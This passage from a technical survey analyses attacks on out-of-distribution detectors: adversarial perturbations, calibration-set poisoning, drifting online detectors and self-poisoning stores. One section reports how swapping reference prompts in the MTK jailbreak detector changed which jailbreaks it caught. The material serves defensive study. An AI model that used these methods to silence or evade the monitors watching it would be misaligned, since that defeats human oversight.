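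Stoica and colleagues argue that PRO and ODIN each protect against only one direction of attack, because each pushes scores one way. Their CIFAR-100 results at 4/255 fit this. PRO raised the AUROC of fDBD from 32.94% to 38.82% with ID images perturbed, but lowered it from 30.40% to 28.38% with OOD images perturbed. ODIN's AUROC was 27.76% with ID images perturbed and 31.36% with OOD images perturbed. The pattern didn't hold on CIFAR-10, where ODIN's AUROC was lower with OOD images perturbed (25.85%) than with ID images perturbed (50.43%).

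#### The cost of the noise

More noise makes the score harder to attack but also hides real differences between images. The next table shows this for GEN with ROSS on CIFAR-10.

| Noise (σ) | Missed, unaltered OOD | Missed, perturbed 2/255 | Missed, perturbed 8/255 | AUROC, perturbed 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 32.2% | 65.6% | 95.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 36.1% | 53.2% | 85.4% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 45.8% | 58.8% | 88.1% | 54.3% |
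| 0.25 | 82.1% | 83.0% | 83.9% | 50.5% |

Stoica and colleagues chose σ = 0.1 as a balance between the two. An operator with a 5% target might prefer 0.05, which missed fewer OOD images at all three attack strengths shown, although its AUROC at 8/255 was lower. Computing time rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds per image, because a graphics processor can score the noisy copies together.

#### Attacks designed for ROSS

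In the main tests, PGD attacked the underlying score rather than the ROSS score. An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence, would account for the noise by averaging gradients over many noisy copies. Stoica and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with five noisy copies and a perturbation limit of 4/255. The adaptive attack was weaker than the ordinary one, leaving AUROC about three points higher. They cite earlier work finding that averaging helps only when the noise is much stronger.

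This is weak evidence of robustness. An adaptive attacker can always use the ordinary attack, so a well-designed adaptive attack should do at least as well. A weaker result suggests that the optimisation did not work properly. Stoica and colleagues describe ROSS as a first line of defence and accept that adversarial training may still be needed against stronger attacks.

### What a certificate can promise

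Testing can only show that particular attacks fail. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within a given limit can change the decision on a particular input. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) applied certification to OOD detection. Median smoothing can also produce certificates, although Stoica and colleagues did not use it to certify ROSS.

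The theorem comes from Chiang and colleagues (2020), and *FS-IQA* (2025) restates it for a system that rates image quality. It limits the total size r of the perturbation, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, which gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. For any perturbation of total size r or less, the smoothed score stays between two percentiles of the scores of the noisy copies of the original input:

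- the lower limit is the percentile at Φ(−r/σ)
- the upper limit is the percentile at Φ(r/σ)

With a fixed threshold τ, this gives a test for individual images. If at least a share Φ(r/σ) of an ID image's noisy copies score at or below τ, no perturbation of size r can make the smoothed detector flag it. Likewise, if more than that share of an OOD image's noisy copies score above τ, the detector will flag it under any such perturbation.

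Certification is difficult because changes to many pixels add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. If an attacker changes each of them by 2/255, the total size of the change is √3,072 × 2/255, or about 0.43, which is 4.3 times the noise level of 0.1. The table shows what a certificate would then require. The last column gives the number of noisy copies needed for 95% confidence, even if all of them fall on the right side of the threshold.

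| Limit per pixel value | Total size divided by σ | Share of copies allowed on the wrong side | Copies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 2.2 | 1.5% | about 200 |
| 2/255 | 4.3 | 7 in a million | about 430,000 |
| 8/255 | 17.4 | 1 in 2 × 10⁶⁷ | about 6 × 10⁶⁷ |

By the same calculation, the 25 copies that ROSS uses could certify a limit of at most about 0.56/255, roughly half a brightness step. If the noise were raised to 0.25, certifying 8/255 would still require that no more than about two copies in a trillion fall on the wrong side, and at that noise level the detector already misses 82.1% of unaltered OOD images. Larger images are harder to certify, because even a change of 1/255 across a 224 × 224 image can total 15 times a noise level of 0.1. The lack of a certificate doesn't mean that an attack will succeed, but this certificate cannot rule one out at the limits most studies use.

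### When an attacker would bother

An attacker who only wants more alarms has easier options than computing gradients. If a detector catches 95% of OOD images, an attacker can double a 5% alarm rate by making OOD images 5.6% of the traffic. ID images perturbed so that every one raises an alarm would still have to make up 5.3%, so the attacker gains little by computing gradients. Simple damage such as pixelation may also be enough, as tests by Yun and colleagues showed.

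Perturbing ID images makes more sense when the attacker wants the system to reject a particular legitimate input, such as the stop sign, or pictures that other people will upload. It also makes more sense if the operator checks which alarms were justified. The operator would count an alarm about an OOD image as correct but one about an ordinary-looking ID image as false, and enough false alarms might persuade them to loosen the threshold. Perturbed images that reach the calibration set could move the threshold directly.

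Attackers have a stronger motive to lower scores. They want a particular OOD image to pass, often with a particular label, and sending more images doesn't achieve that. *Better the Devil you Know* (2019) showed that attackers who want a chosen label can start from OOD images. Up to 97.3% of its perturbed images received that label and also evaded MagNet, a detector of adversarial examples. A user could also perturb ordinary images to keep them from review. In tests by Lorenz and colleagues, the maximum softmax detector flagged 0.7% of the images that PGD produced. If such images made up 20% of the traffic, the overall false alarm rate would fall from 5% to about 4.1%.

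Most of these attacks need the model's parameters. An attacker without them can perturb images against a different model and then use those images on the target, but this worked poorly against ATD. With both ID and OOD images perturbed, ATD's AUROC was at least 86.5% under these transferred attacks, compared with 69.3% under a direct attack. Stoica and colleagues also found that attacks without access to the parameters could not reliably affect ROSS with perturbations of up to 8/255.

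Larger, visible changes can succeed without any gradients. Chen and colleagues made 75 versions of each OOD image, using 15 common kinds of damage such as blur and noise at five strengths, and kept the version with the lowest OOD score. On CIFAR-10, the maximum softmax detector missed 100% of these images, up from 50.54% before the damage. Outlier exposure missed 56.25% and ATOM 25.26%. An attacker who can see only whether an image passes could run much the same search by submitting versions until one gets through. This would take up to 75 submissions per image, and each failure would raise an alarm.

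## Tampering with the data that set the threshold or the score

An attacker who can alter the calibration set before a detector is deployed has to act only once, because the engineer computes the threshold from the altered scores and the detector then applies it to every user's inputs. Some detectors also compare each input with stored reference data, so altering that data changes the scores. Detectors that keep recalibrating give an attacker more chances, but the calculations here assume that the engineer sets the threshold only once.

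Calibration data often come from the same sources as training data. *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests detectors that learn from a plant's past sensor readings. It contaminates only the training data, but acknowledges that this may be optimistic, since compromising the database that holds the readings could also affect the calibration data. Organisations that pool their calibration data also have to trust each other. *Certifiably Byzantine-Robust Federated Conformal Prediction* (Kang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence for pools in which some participants are malicious.

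### Planting and replacing scores

Suppose planted examples make up a share e of a large calibration set, and a fraction h of them score above the threshold that results. The engineer places the threshold so that a share α of the whole set lies above it. If F is the share of genuine examples above the threshold, which is also the true false alarm rate, then

(1 − e)F + eh = α

F = (α − eh) / (1 − e)

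If every planted example has an extreme score, h is 1. Planting 2% of the set then lowers a 5% false alarm rate to 3/98, or about 3.1%, and planting 5% can lower it to nearly zero. If every planted example has a low score, h is 0 and the rate rises only to 5%/(1 − e), so an attacker would have to plant half the set to double it.

An attacker can raise the false alarm rate much more by changing existing examples in the calibration set than by adding the same number of new ones. Replacing the highest-scoring fraction e of the set with low-scoring examples raises the rate from α to F = α + e, so when α is 5%, altering 5% of the set doubles the rate.

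| Share of the set altered | Extreme scores planted | Low scores planted | Highest-scoring examples replaced with low-scoring ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 5.1% | 7% |
| 4% | 1.0% | 5.2% | 9% |
| 5% | about 0% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | about 0% | 5.6% | 15% |
| 50% | about 0% | 10% | 55% |

The asymmetry arises because few scores lie above the threshold. With 1,000 calibration scores, the threshold is the 951st smallest, which leaves 49 above it. Each extreme planted score takes one of those 49 places. A low planted score joins the 951 at or below the threshold, where one more makes little difference. Replacing a top score with a low one leaves one fewer score above the threshold, so the threshold moves down by one rank to keep 49 above it.

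*Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, 2026) proves matching limits for methods that predict a range of values. Once contamination reaches the target rate α, planted scores can raise the threshold without limit but lower it only by a bounded amount. In the paper's tests on abalone measurements, less deliberate contamination, such as shifted averages and heavy-tailed noise, usually moved the threshold less than planting a single extreme value repeatedly.

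### Which attack to expect

Lowering the false alarm rate is easier than raising it, because the attacker only has to add examples and doesn't need to know how the existing ones score. It also helps an attacker who wants to get OOD inputs past the detector. In the earlier bell-curve example, the detector normally misses 8.8% of OOD inputs. It misses 13.0% when planted examples with extreme scores make up 2% of the calibration set, and 24.5% when they make up 4%.

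The planted inputs don't have to be extreme. In the same example, if ordinary OOD inputs make up 5% of the set, the false alarm rate falls to about 1.2% and the detector misses 23% of OOD inputs. An engineer who looks through the set might notice the planted inputs. ID images perturbed to score highly would be harder to spot because they still look normal.

To raise the false alarm rate by much, an attacker needs to know which existing examples score highest and change or delete them. The attacker is therefore likely to be an insider or someone who has broken into the data store. Anyone else who wants more alarms would probably do better to send the detector unusual inputs once it is in use.

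An operator can check the threshold on a separate, trusted sample, but a small shift is hard to confirm. Among 1,000 trusted ID examples, an untampered threshold with a 5% false alarm rate would flag about 50, and a tampered one with a 3.1% rate would flag about 31. If the calibration set also had 1,000 examples, the count would have a standard deviation of about 10 from chance alone. Differences between curated and real inputs can change the rate much more than this, so the trusted sample has to resemble the calibration data.

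### Conformal p-values and accidental contamination

Researchers often describe the same threshold rule as a statistical test. For n calibration scores and a new input x, the conformal p-value is

p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector raises an alarm when an input's p-value, p(x), is at or below the target false alarm rate, α. If seven of 200 calibration scores are at least as high as the input's score, p(x) is (7 + 1)/(200 + 1), or 4.0%, and a detector with a 5% target flags the input. Each extremely high score added to the calibration set raises that count by one for almost every later input, which raises the p-values and suppresses alarms.

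Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, studied what happens when OOD examples get into the calibration set unnoticed. They proved a bound on the false alarm rate that, for large sets, agrees with the formula for F above. It implies that contamination pushes the false alarm rate below the target α whenever h is greater than α. For a 5% target, that means more than 5% of the contaminating examples score above the threshold. Any detector that does better than chance on those examples meets this condition, so accidental contamination usually reduces false alarms.

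The false alarm rate rises above its target only if the contaminating examples score above the threshold less often than ordinary inputs do. An attacker could cause this by planting OOD inputs that the detector mistakes for ID ones, but by the formula, the rate still cannot exceed α/(1 − e).

Contamination usually lowers the false alarm rate. *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (Araz and Spannowsky, 2026) simulates this in particle physics, where traces of a new particle can leak into data that should contain only known processes. With 5% contamination, a nominal 5% false alarm rate fell to about 0.9%. By the formula, about 83% of the leaked events must have scored above the threshold. Araz and Spannowsky describe this as failing safe, because the error cannot produce a false discovery, but warn that adversarial or low-scoring contamination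 may not fail safe. In a security filter, the same error would let more attacks through.

### Cleaning the calibration set

Deleting the highest-scoring examples to remove tampered data also removes genuine ones, which raises the false alarm rate just as it would if an attacker deleted them. With a 5% target, deleting the top 5% of a clean set before setting the threshold would raise the rate to about 9.8%.

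Bashari and colleagues proposed a method called Label-Trim, which uses a small amount of human labelling:

1. Score every calibration example.
2. Have a person check the m highest-scoring ones, for example 50.
3. Remove only those that the person confirms are OOD.
4. Compute p-values from the examples that remain.

The proof requires m to be at most α(n + 1). The false alarm rate then exceeds α by at most about 1/n₀, where n₀ is the number of genuine examples, provided any remaining outliers tend to score highly.

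The method was tested on three tabular datasets and six image datasets. In the image tests, CIFAR-10 supplied the in-distribution images, and the training data were contaminated at the same rate as the calibration set. The table shows the average false alarm rate in the image tests when the target rate was 1%.

| Treatment of the calibration set | 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated |
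|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Top scores deleted unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |
| Label-Trim with 50 labels | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| All outliers removed | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% |

At 5% contamination, the detector caught 1.79 times as many outliers with Label-Trim as with the untreated set, and would have caught 1.96 times as many if every outlier had been removed from the set. The untreated detector still raised some alarms, even though the contamination was five times the target rate. The formula suggests that only about one in eight of the contaminating images scored above the threshold, so accidental contamination did much less damage than planted extreme scores could have.

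Labeling a random sample of 50 examples instead didn't work. The smallest possible p-value from 50 clean examples is 1/51, or about 2%, so a detector with a 1% target false alarm rate could never raise an alarm.

Label-Trim was designed for accidental contamination, but it would also catch crude planting, because the person checks the most extreme scores first. An attacker could get around it by planting more examples than the person has time to label. If 100 of 1,000 calibration examples are extreme plants and the person removes 50, the other 50 are enough to stop a detector with a 5% target from raising alarms. Perturbed ID images might also pass the check. A dishonest labeller could raise the false alarm rate by marking genuine high-scoring ID examples as OOD. With the largest labelling budget the proof allows, this would nearly double the rate.

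### Limits that hold for any allowed tampering

*Data Poisoning Attacks against Conformal Prediction*, by Li, Chen and colleagues, presents attacks on conformal prediction that work without access to the model's internals. The attacks target prediction sets (lists of plausible labels), and the certified defences against such tampering also apply to these sets.

Those defences can be applied to an OOD detector by treating "ordinary" as the only possible label and raising an alarm when the prediction set is empty. Coverage, the share of inputs whose set contains the true label, is then the share of ID inputs that pass, so a 90% coverage guarantee limits the false alarm rate to at most 10%.

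For a detector with a single score, the engineer can bound the original threshold using ranks alone. Suppose an attacker may have altered up to 20 of 1,000 calibration scores. With a 5% target, the original threshold must lie between the 931st and 971st smallest of the current scores. Using the 971st keeps the average false alarm rate at or below 5%, but the rate is only 3.0% if nobody tampered with the data. Using the 931st ensures that the threshold is no higher than the original, but the rate is 7.0% on untouched data. If the attacker may have altered 50 scores, the current scores give no upper limit for the original threshold.

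If planting is the only concern, the engineer can instead lower the target false alarm rate. Zhang and colleagues discuss lowering it from α to α(1 − e), where e is the fraction of the set that is planted. If that fraction is 5%, a target of 4.75% keeps the true rate at or below 5%, and they proved that no smaller reduction works in every case. But lowering the target also raises the threshold, which makes the detector slightly more vulnerable to planted extreme scores.

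#### Checking every possible calibration set

*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) assumes that an attacker altered at most k calibration points and changed each by no more than a set amount. The method considers every original calibration set that such changes could have turned into the observed one, and uses the most cautious threshold that any of these sets would give. It averages scores over noisy copies of the input to limit how far each score could have moved. With 100 to 150 calibration points, standard optimisation software finds the threshold within minutes.

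In one test on CIFAR-10 with a 90% coverage target, the attacker changed the labels of calibration images. Changing one label lowered ordinary conformal prediction's coverage from 89.7% to 87.2%, and changing two lowered it to 85.9%. The certified version's coverage stayed at 90.0% and 90.1%, respectively, but its average prediction set on clean data grew from 1.41 labels to 1.58 and 1.62. Many OOD scores don't use the label, so this attack matters mainly for detectors that set a separate threshold for each true class.

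Altering the images themselves affects any OOD score. Protecting against more or larger changes makes predictions less specific. When Zargarbashi and colleagues protected against a total change of up to 0.12 to each of three images, their prediction sets averaged 1.84 of the ten possible labels, compared with 7.32 when they protected against a change of up to 0.25 to every image. An OOD detector with that much protection would probably raise very few alarms.

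For alarms, the guarantee limits only the false alarm rate. It doesn't stop an attacker from raising the threshold to get OOD inputs through. To prevent that, an engineer would have to use the same search to find the lowest possible threshold. The method also covers only changes to existing points, whereas the easiest way to suppress alarms is to add new points.

#### Splitting the data and voting

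*Provably Reliable Conformal Prediction Sets in the Presence of Data Poisoning* (Scholten and Günnemann, 2024) considers an attacker who can add and delete points as well as alter them. The method divides the calibration data into separate parts, computes a threshold from each, and keeps a label only if it passes enough of the thresholds. The sum of an image's pixel values determines its part, so adding or deleting one image affects only one part. Altering an image counts as a deletion and an addition.

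One experiment used 1,000 CIFAR-10 calibration images, divided into 22 parts, with a 90% coverage target. More than 93% of the prediction sets were guaranteed not to lose a label with up to four poisoned points, and more than 87% were guaranteed not to gain one with up to 15. Adding a label takes more poisoning than removing one because the voting rule, by calculation, requires at least 18 of the 22 parts to accept a label. An attacker can remove a label that every part accepts by changing five votes, but must change 18 to add one that every part rejects.

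For an OOD detector, the first guarantee means that an input that used to pass will still pass, and the second means that an input that used to raise an alarm will still raise one. These guarantees apply to individual inputs, so to get a limit on the false alarm rate, an engineer would have to take the rate on clean data and add the share of ID inputs that pass without a guarantee. The published percentages come from sets of ten possible labels, so they don't carry over directly to OOD detectors.

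With a 5% false alarm target and 22 parts, the same voting rule would raise an alarm when at least four parts flag an input. Each part would need at least 19 examples after any deletions, or 418 in total. But splitting 1,000 examples this way would make the detector easier to silence. Two extreme scores can silence a part with about 45 examples, and the attacker has to silence 19 parts. That takes 38 planted images, compared with 52 for a single threshold based on all 1,000 examples. The attacker could steer each image into the right part by slightly changing a pixel.

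Protecting the score is harder than protecting the threshold. Scholten and Günnemann also trained 100 classifiers on separate parts of the training data and had them vote. With four poisoned training images, this method could guarantee that just over 34% of prediction sets would not lose a label, and the average set had 3.18 labels, compared with 0.94 in the calibration test.

### Altering the reference data

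Tampering with training or reference data before calibration doesn't necessarily change the false alarm rate. Scholten and Günnemann point out that if the calibration data are clean and exchangeable with later inputs, the coverage guarantee holds however badly the classifier performs. Likewise, an OOD detector would still flag about 5% of ID inputs, but it might miss many more OOD ones, and an operator who monitored only the false alarm rate would not notice.

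An attacker who tampered with a nearest-neighbour detector's training data could get a chosen OOD image accepted while hardly changing the scores of ordinary images. The version that Sun and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 measures the distance from an input to the 50th closest training image. If an attacker planted 50 near-copies of an OOD image among the 50,000 training images, that distance would be close to zero for the OOD image, and the detector would accept it. This follows from how the score works and is not an experimental result.

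Tehabsim and colleagues tested how reference data affects the jailbreak detector MTK. MTK uses 800 malicious reference prompts, 600 of them from the PKU-SafeRLHF collection. The researchers replaced 200 of those 600 with prompts resembling the SAA family of jailbreaks, which attach an optimised string of text to a harmful request. As a control, they replaced the same number with other PKU-SafeRLHF prompts. They set a new threshold each time, with a 5% false alarm target. The table shows the share of attacks caught, averaged over three versions of the reference data.

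| Language model | SAA, original references | SAA, control | SAA, SAA-like references | Other 11 families, original references | Other 11 families, SAA-like references |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 4.0% | 0.0% | 70.6% | 61.0% | 56.4% |
| Llama 3 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 100% | 78.5% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8% | 35.7% | 32.4% | 47.2% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1% | 0.9% | 100% | 56.3% | 49.2% |

On Llama 3, the detector missed nearly every SAA prompt before the change and caught all of them after it. On Mistral, the change slightly reduced detection of SAA and cut average detection of the other families by four-fifths. The control replacement lowered that average only to 41.7%, so the content of the new prompts caused most of the drop.

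The results differ between models partly because of where SAA prompts originally fell among the references. These prompts had fewer malicious references among their neighbours than harmless prompts did on Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna, but more on Mistral, which fits the detector's better initial results on that model.

The researchers replaced the data in a controlled test of whether reference data affect detection, and their threat model assumes that attackers cannot tamper with the detector. A real attacker would need write access to the reference data. The Mistral result suggests that such an attacker could disguise the damage as an improvement, because a careful engineer might also add examples of a known jailbreak.

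Setting a new threshold after each replacement also kept the false alarm rate near its target. If someone changed the references after the engineer set the threshold, the scores of harmless prompts could shift and the false alarm rate could rise or fall. Tehabsim and colleagues did not measure this.

Even random choices of reference data can have large effects. When the researchers redrew the references for Mistral and used the same test prompts, detection of SAA ranged from 0% to 100%. Llama 2's 1,600 references included three badly formatted prompts that often ranked close to SAA prompts. Replacing just these three with ordinary malicious prompts lowered the AUROC for SAA.

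## Detectors that learn or recalibrate while in use

Ordinary inputs change over time, so a fixed threshold gradually goes out of date. Updating the detector with recent inputs can address this, but it also lets anyone who can send inputs influence the updates without touching any stored data. An attacker can do this slowly, with inputs that never raise an alarm.

### Dragging the centre of a detector

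Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out what such an attacker can achieve against the online centroid detector, one of the simplest detectors. It scores each input by its distance from a centre, which is the average of its training points. It raises an alarm when the distance exceeds a fixed radius, and shifts the centre slightly after each input it accepts. The attacker wants it to accept a particular malicious input that lies outside the radius, and can add inputs but not change or delete existing ones.

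The best strategy is to place each planted point at the edge of the accepted region, on the straight line from the centre to the malicious input. The detector accepts the point, and the centre moves towards the malicious input by 1/n of a radius, where n is the number of points in the average. The next planted point can then lie slightly further along the line.

An attacker can move the detector's centre faster if the detector discards points as it receives new ones. If it starts with n points and averages every point it has ever received, each new point counts for less than the one before, and i planted points move the centre by at most ln(1 + i/n) radii. Moving it by three radii would take about 19n points. If the average always covers n points, i planted points move the centre by i/n radii, so 3n are enough. Averaging every point is much safer, but the detector then adapts poorly to real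 changes, which was the reason for updating it.

These figures assume that the attacker sends all the traffic. Otherwise, other people's inputs keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the inputs and the centre has moved by D radii, an average input pushes it forward by ν/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

An attacker with 5% of the traffic can therefore move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average, however long the attack lasts.

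Kloft and Laskov tested this on recorded web requests and 20 kinds of exploit. The exploits lay between 0.058 and 0.179 radii outside the accepted region, so an attacker would need to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to get them accepted. In a simulated attack with one exploit, for which the formula gave a minimum of 15.2%, the attacker succeeded with 16% of the traffic and failed with 14%.

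### Halting updates when false alarms rise

The formula also assumes that the detector keeps accepting everyone else's inputs. As the centre moves, some ordinary inputs on the far side fall outside the radius. They raise false alarms and no longer pull the centre back, so the attack speeds up.

To prevent this, Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new inputs back, for example for 24 hours, until there are enough to estimate the false alarm rate. If the rate is above a limit α, the operator reloads a safe earlier version of the detector and switches off updates for a time. The average displacement then stays at or below

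(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic, a limit of 0.5% gives 0.058 radii, close to the original 0.053, while a limit of 10% gives 0.17. The safeguard therefore works best for detectors that rarely raise false alarms, like the one in these tests, which flagged 0.1% of ordinary requests. A detector that normally flags 5% would need a limit above 5%, which weakens the safeguard.

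Kloft and Laskov mention "red herring" attacks, in which someone sends junk to cause false alarms, but do not analyze them. An attacker could use such junk to trigger the halt if the operator estimates the false alarm rate from incoming traffic and cannot separate junk from ordinary inputs. By the weighted average, raising the rate from 0.1% to 0.5% would take junk amounting to only 0.4% of the traffic, far less than the 5.5% needed to hide even the easiest exploit. The detector would then stop adapting, and its false alarm rate could climb as ordinary inputs changed. This is an inference from the safeguard's design, and no experiment has tested it here. Measuring the rate on a trusted sample would keep junk out of the estimate, but the sample would also go out of date.

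### Poisoning a water plant's detector

More complex detectors may be harder for an attacker to shift gradually. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) tested an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses recent sensor readings and then tries to reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction error exceeds a fixed threshold, and the operator regularly retrains it on new readings that raised no alarm.

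The attacker knows everything about the detector and can falsify sensor readings. In the simpler attack, the attacker moves the readings step by step towards the false values that the attacker wants the detector to accept. If a step would raise an alarm, the attacker takes a smaller one. The other attack uses gradients to calculate how retraining on each planted sequence will change the network.

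Kravchik and Shabtai tried to hide ten attacks recorded at a small-scale water treatment plant, such as false water levels that cause a tank to overflow. They could not hide any at full size, but they hid weaker versions of four. Adding two related sensors to the model stopped three of these, and halving the threshold stopped the fourth. They suggest that it is hard for the network to learn a false pattern without also getting normal readings wrong, because the laws of physics tie the readings together.

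Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2020) contradicted this reassuring result within the year. In *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, they attacked the same kind of detector using data from the same plant. The step-by-step method hid six of seven attacks at every sequence length tested, sometimes with a single planted sequence. With a stricter threshold, it hid the seventh only when the detector examined very short sequences.

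The size of the false readings probably explains part of the difference. The first study used the recorded attacks, some of which pushed readings far beyond a sensor's normal range. The second recreated the attacks on normal data and changed each reading by no more than the width of that range. An autoencoder may therefore resist attacks with extreme false readings much better than attacks with moderate ones.

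Lower thresholds made poisoning harder in both studies. Kravchik and colleagues could lower the threshold from 0.2 to 0.05 without causing any false alarms on the plant data. But if an OOD detector's threshold is set at the 95th percentile, any reduction would make it flag more ordinary inputs.

Both studies looked for attacks that would hide false readings without causing false alarms. When the planted data made the detector flag clean readings, the algorithms added clean sequences until those alarms stopped. An attacker who wanted false alarms could presumably skip that step, but neither study tested this.

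### How a detector can poison itself

Some adaptive detectors fail even without an attacker. They store the most unusual inputs they have received and give higher scores to later inputs that resemble them. Balachandran (2026) showed in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* that such a store can fill up with ordinary inputs.

The detector adds a fixed fraction of every batch to the store. OOD inputs often arrive in bursts, so many batches contain none, and the detector stores the most unusual ordinary inputs from those batches instead. Other ordinary inputs that resemble these then get higher scores, which makes them more likely to enter the store too.

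Let ρ be the share of the store that consists of ordinary inputs. Balachandran models the probability that the next stored input is also ordinary as

q(ρ) = a + bρ

Here, a is the probability of a mistake when the store is clean, and b measures how strongly past mistakes lead to new ones. If q(ρ) is greater than ρ, the ordinary share grows, and if it is smaller, the share shrinks. The share settles where ρ = a + bρ, which gives

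ρ = a / (1 − b)

If b is 1 or more, or if the formula gives a value above 1, the store eventually contains only ordinary inputs.

Balachandran fitted this line to 4.3 million additions to the store, across 96 combinations of models and data that covered images, text and documents, and the fit was almost perfect. When OOD inputs made up 1% of the stream, a was 0.94 and b was 0.03, so the ordinary share should settle at 0.94/0.97, or about 97%. When they made up half the stream, a was 0.02 and b was 0.90, so the share should settle at 0.02/0.10, or 20%.

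| OOD share of the stream | a | b | Ordinary share of the store, a/(1 − b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.94 | 0.03 | 97% |
| 5% | 0.51 | 0.42 | 88% |
| 10% | 0.17 | 0.77 | 74% |
| 50% | 0.02 | 0.90 | 20% |

The store is therefore least reliable when OOD inputs are rare, as they are in most systems. When 1% of inputs are OOD, even a clean store would receive 94% ordinary inputs because the detector has to store something, so feedback matters little. When 10% are OOD, feedback raises the ordinary share of the store from an initial 17% to 74%. An attacker might exploit this using only ordinary inputs. Doubling the traffic with them could cut the OOD share from 10% to 5% and so raise the ordinary share of the store from 74% to 88%.

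Balachandran describes b = 1 as a critical point above which the store always fills completely. None of the 96 combinations in these experiments reached b = 1. With all the data pooled, b was 0.947 and a was 0.048, which gives an ordinary share of about 91%.

In bursty streams with at most 10% OOD inputs, more than 90% of the stored inputs were ordinary. AUROC fell by 0.163 on average compared with the same detector without updates, and by 0.114 when Balachandran repeated the experiment with new random seeds. At 1% OOD inputs, updating made all 96 combinations worse. In a smaller test, the average drop in AUROC grew from 0.08 when the detector stored 5% of each batch to 0.37 when it stored half. Detectors that store the most ordinary-looking inputs instead did much better, with an average drop of 0.026.

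The detector with the store of unusual inputs flagged almost nothing at its fixed threshold, so its false alarm rate fell towards zero. This happened even though the mechanism makes ordinary inputs look more unusual, which might suggest that false alarms would rise. An operator could mistake the lower rate for an improvement.

### Comparing new examples with a frozen reserve

Balachandran breaks the feedback loop with a gate called WARDEN, which decides what may enter the store. It compares each candidate with a fixed reserve of ID examples and never with the store itself:

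1. Score every input in the batch with the original score, which never changes.
2. Compute each input's conformal p-value, p, against the reserve.
3. Convert it to e = 0.1 × p^(−0.9), which is larger for more unusual inputs.
4. Find the largest number k for which the k highest values of e are all at least (batch size)/(0.1 × k), and store those k inputs. If no such k exists, store nothing.

With a reserve of 1,500 examples and batches of 64, at least nine inputs in a batch must score above nearly all of the reserve before the detector stores any of them. A batch of ordinary inputs rarely meets this condition. Balachandran proved that under this condition the detector stores at most about 0.62 ordinary inputs per batch on average, whatever the store already contains, so storing ordinary inputs by mistake no longer leads it to store more. In the standard tests, ordinary inputs never made up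 more than 11.1% of the store. The false alarm rate averaged 5.6%, against a target of 10%.

The gate makes the store safe, but with the features in these tests, an operator would catch more OOD inputs without a store. WARDEN splits its false alarm budget between the original score and a comparison with the store. It caught a median of 11 percentage points fewer OOD inputs than a detector that used the whole budget for the original score.

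Balachandran also tested an attacker who moves the features of each OOD input towards those of the most similar reserve example. Moving them a quarter of the way cut the share of OOD inputs caught from 61.5% to 21.6%, and moving them three-quarters of the way cut it to 0.4%. The store stayed clean and the false alarm rate dropped from 5.8% to 4.5%, so the gate protected ordinary inputs from extra alarms, but it did not stop OOD inputs from getting through.

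All these guarantees require current ID inputs to be exchangeable with the reserve. The experiments met this condition because the reserve and the ID inputs in the stream came from the same held-out data. In real use, the reserve would become older than the inputs compared with it. If ID inputs drifted towards higher scores, more of them would look unusual beside the old reserve, and both false alarms and wrong additions to the store would increase. Balachandran acknowledges the increase in wrong additions.

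An attacker might be able to cause such drift by changing the mix of ordinary classes. Balachandran's proof holds for any OOD inputs the attacker chooses, but only if the ordinary inputs keep matching the reserve. Refreshing the reserve from unchecked traffic would keep it current but let the attacker influence it.

### Correcting the threshold without labels

A detector left unchanged can also raise too many false alarms. When Balachandran set thresholds on training data with a 10% target, they flagged 19.4% of ordinary test inputs. Balachandran attributes this to drift, mainly a change in how widely the features vary. Part of the excess probably comes from using training data, because some of the tests used CIFAR-10, whose training and test photographs come from the same source. Calibrating on held-out examples, as engineers normally do, would avoid that part. Real changes in the inputs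 can do more damage, as pixelation did in tests by Yun and colleagues.

Balachandran's correction, CDC, sets a new threshold from the scores of recent inputs without knowing which are OOD. If all of them were ordinary, the detector could flag the highest-scoring 10% to meet a target false alarm rate α of 10%. Since some may be OOD, CDC estimates an upper limit c on the OOD share and flags only the top α(1 − c) of all inputs, minus a margin for sampling error.

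For example, if α is 10% and c is 5%, the method flags at most 9.5% of all inputs. Even if every flagged input were ordinary, they would make up 9.5/95, or 10%, of the ordinary inputs. The false alarm rate therefore stays within its target as long as c is not too low.

To estimate c, the method compares recent scores with the old reserve. About half of all ordinary inputs should have a p-value above 0.5. If only 45% of recent inputs do, the estimate is 1 − 0.45/0.5, or 10%, before a safety margin. Drift towards higher scores makes this estimate too high and leads to fewer false alarms. OOD inputs with ordinary-looking scores can make it too low. An operator can instead set c to the largest OOD share the system is meant to handle.

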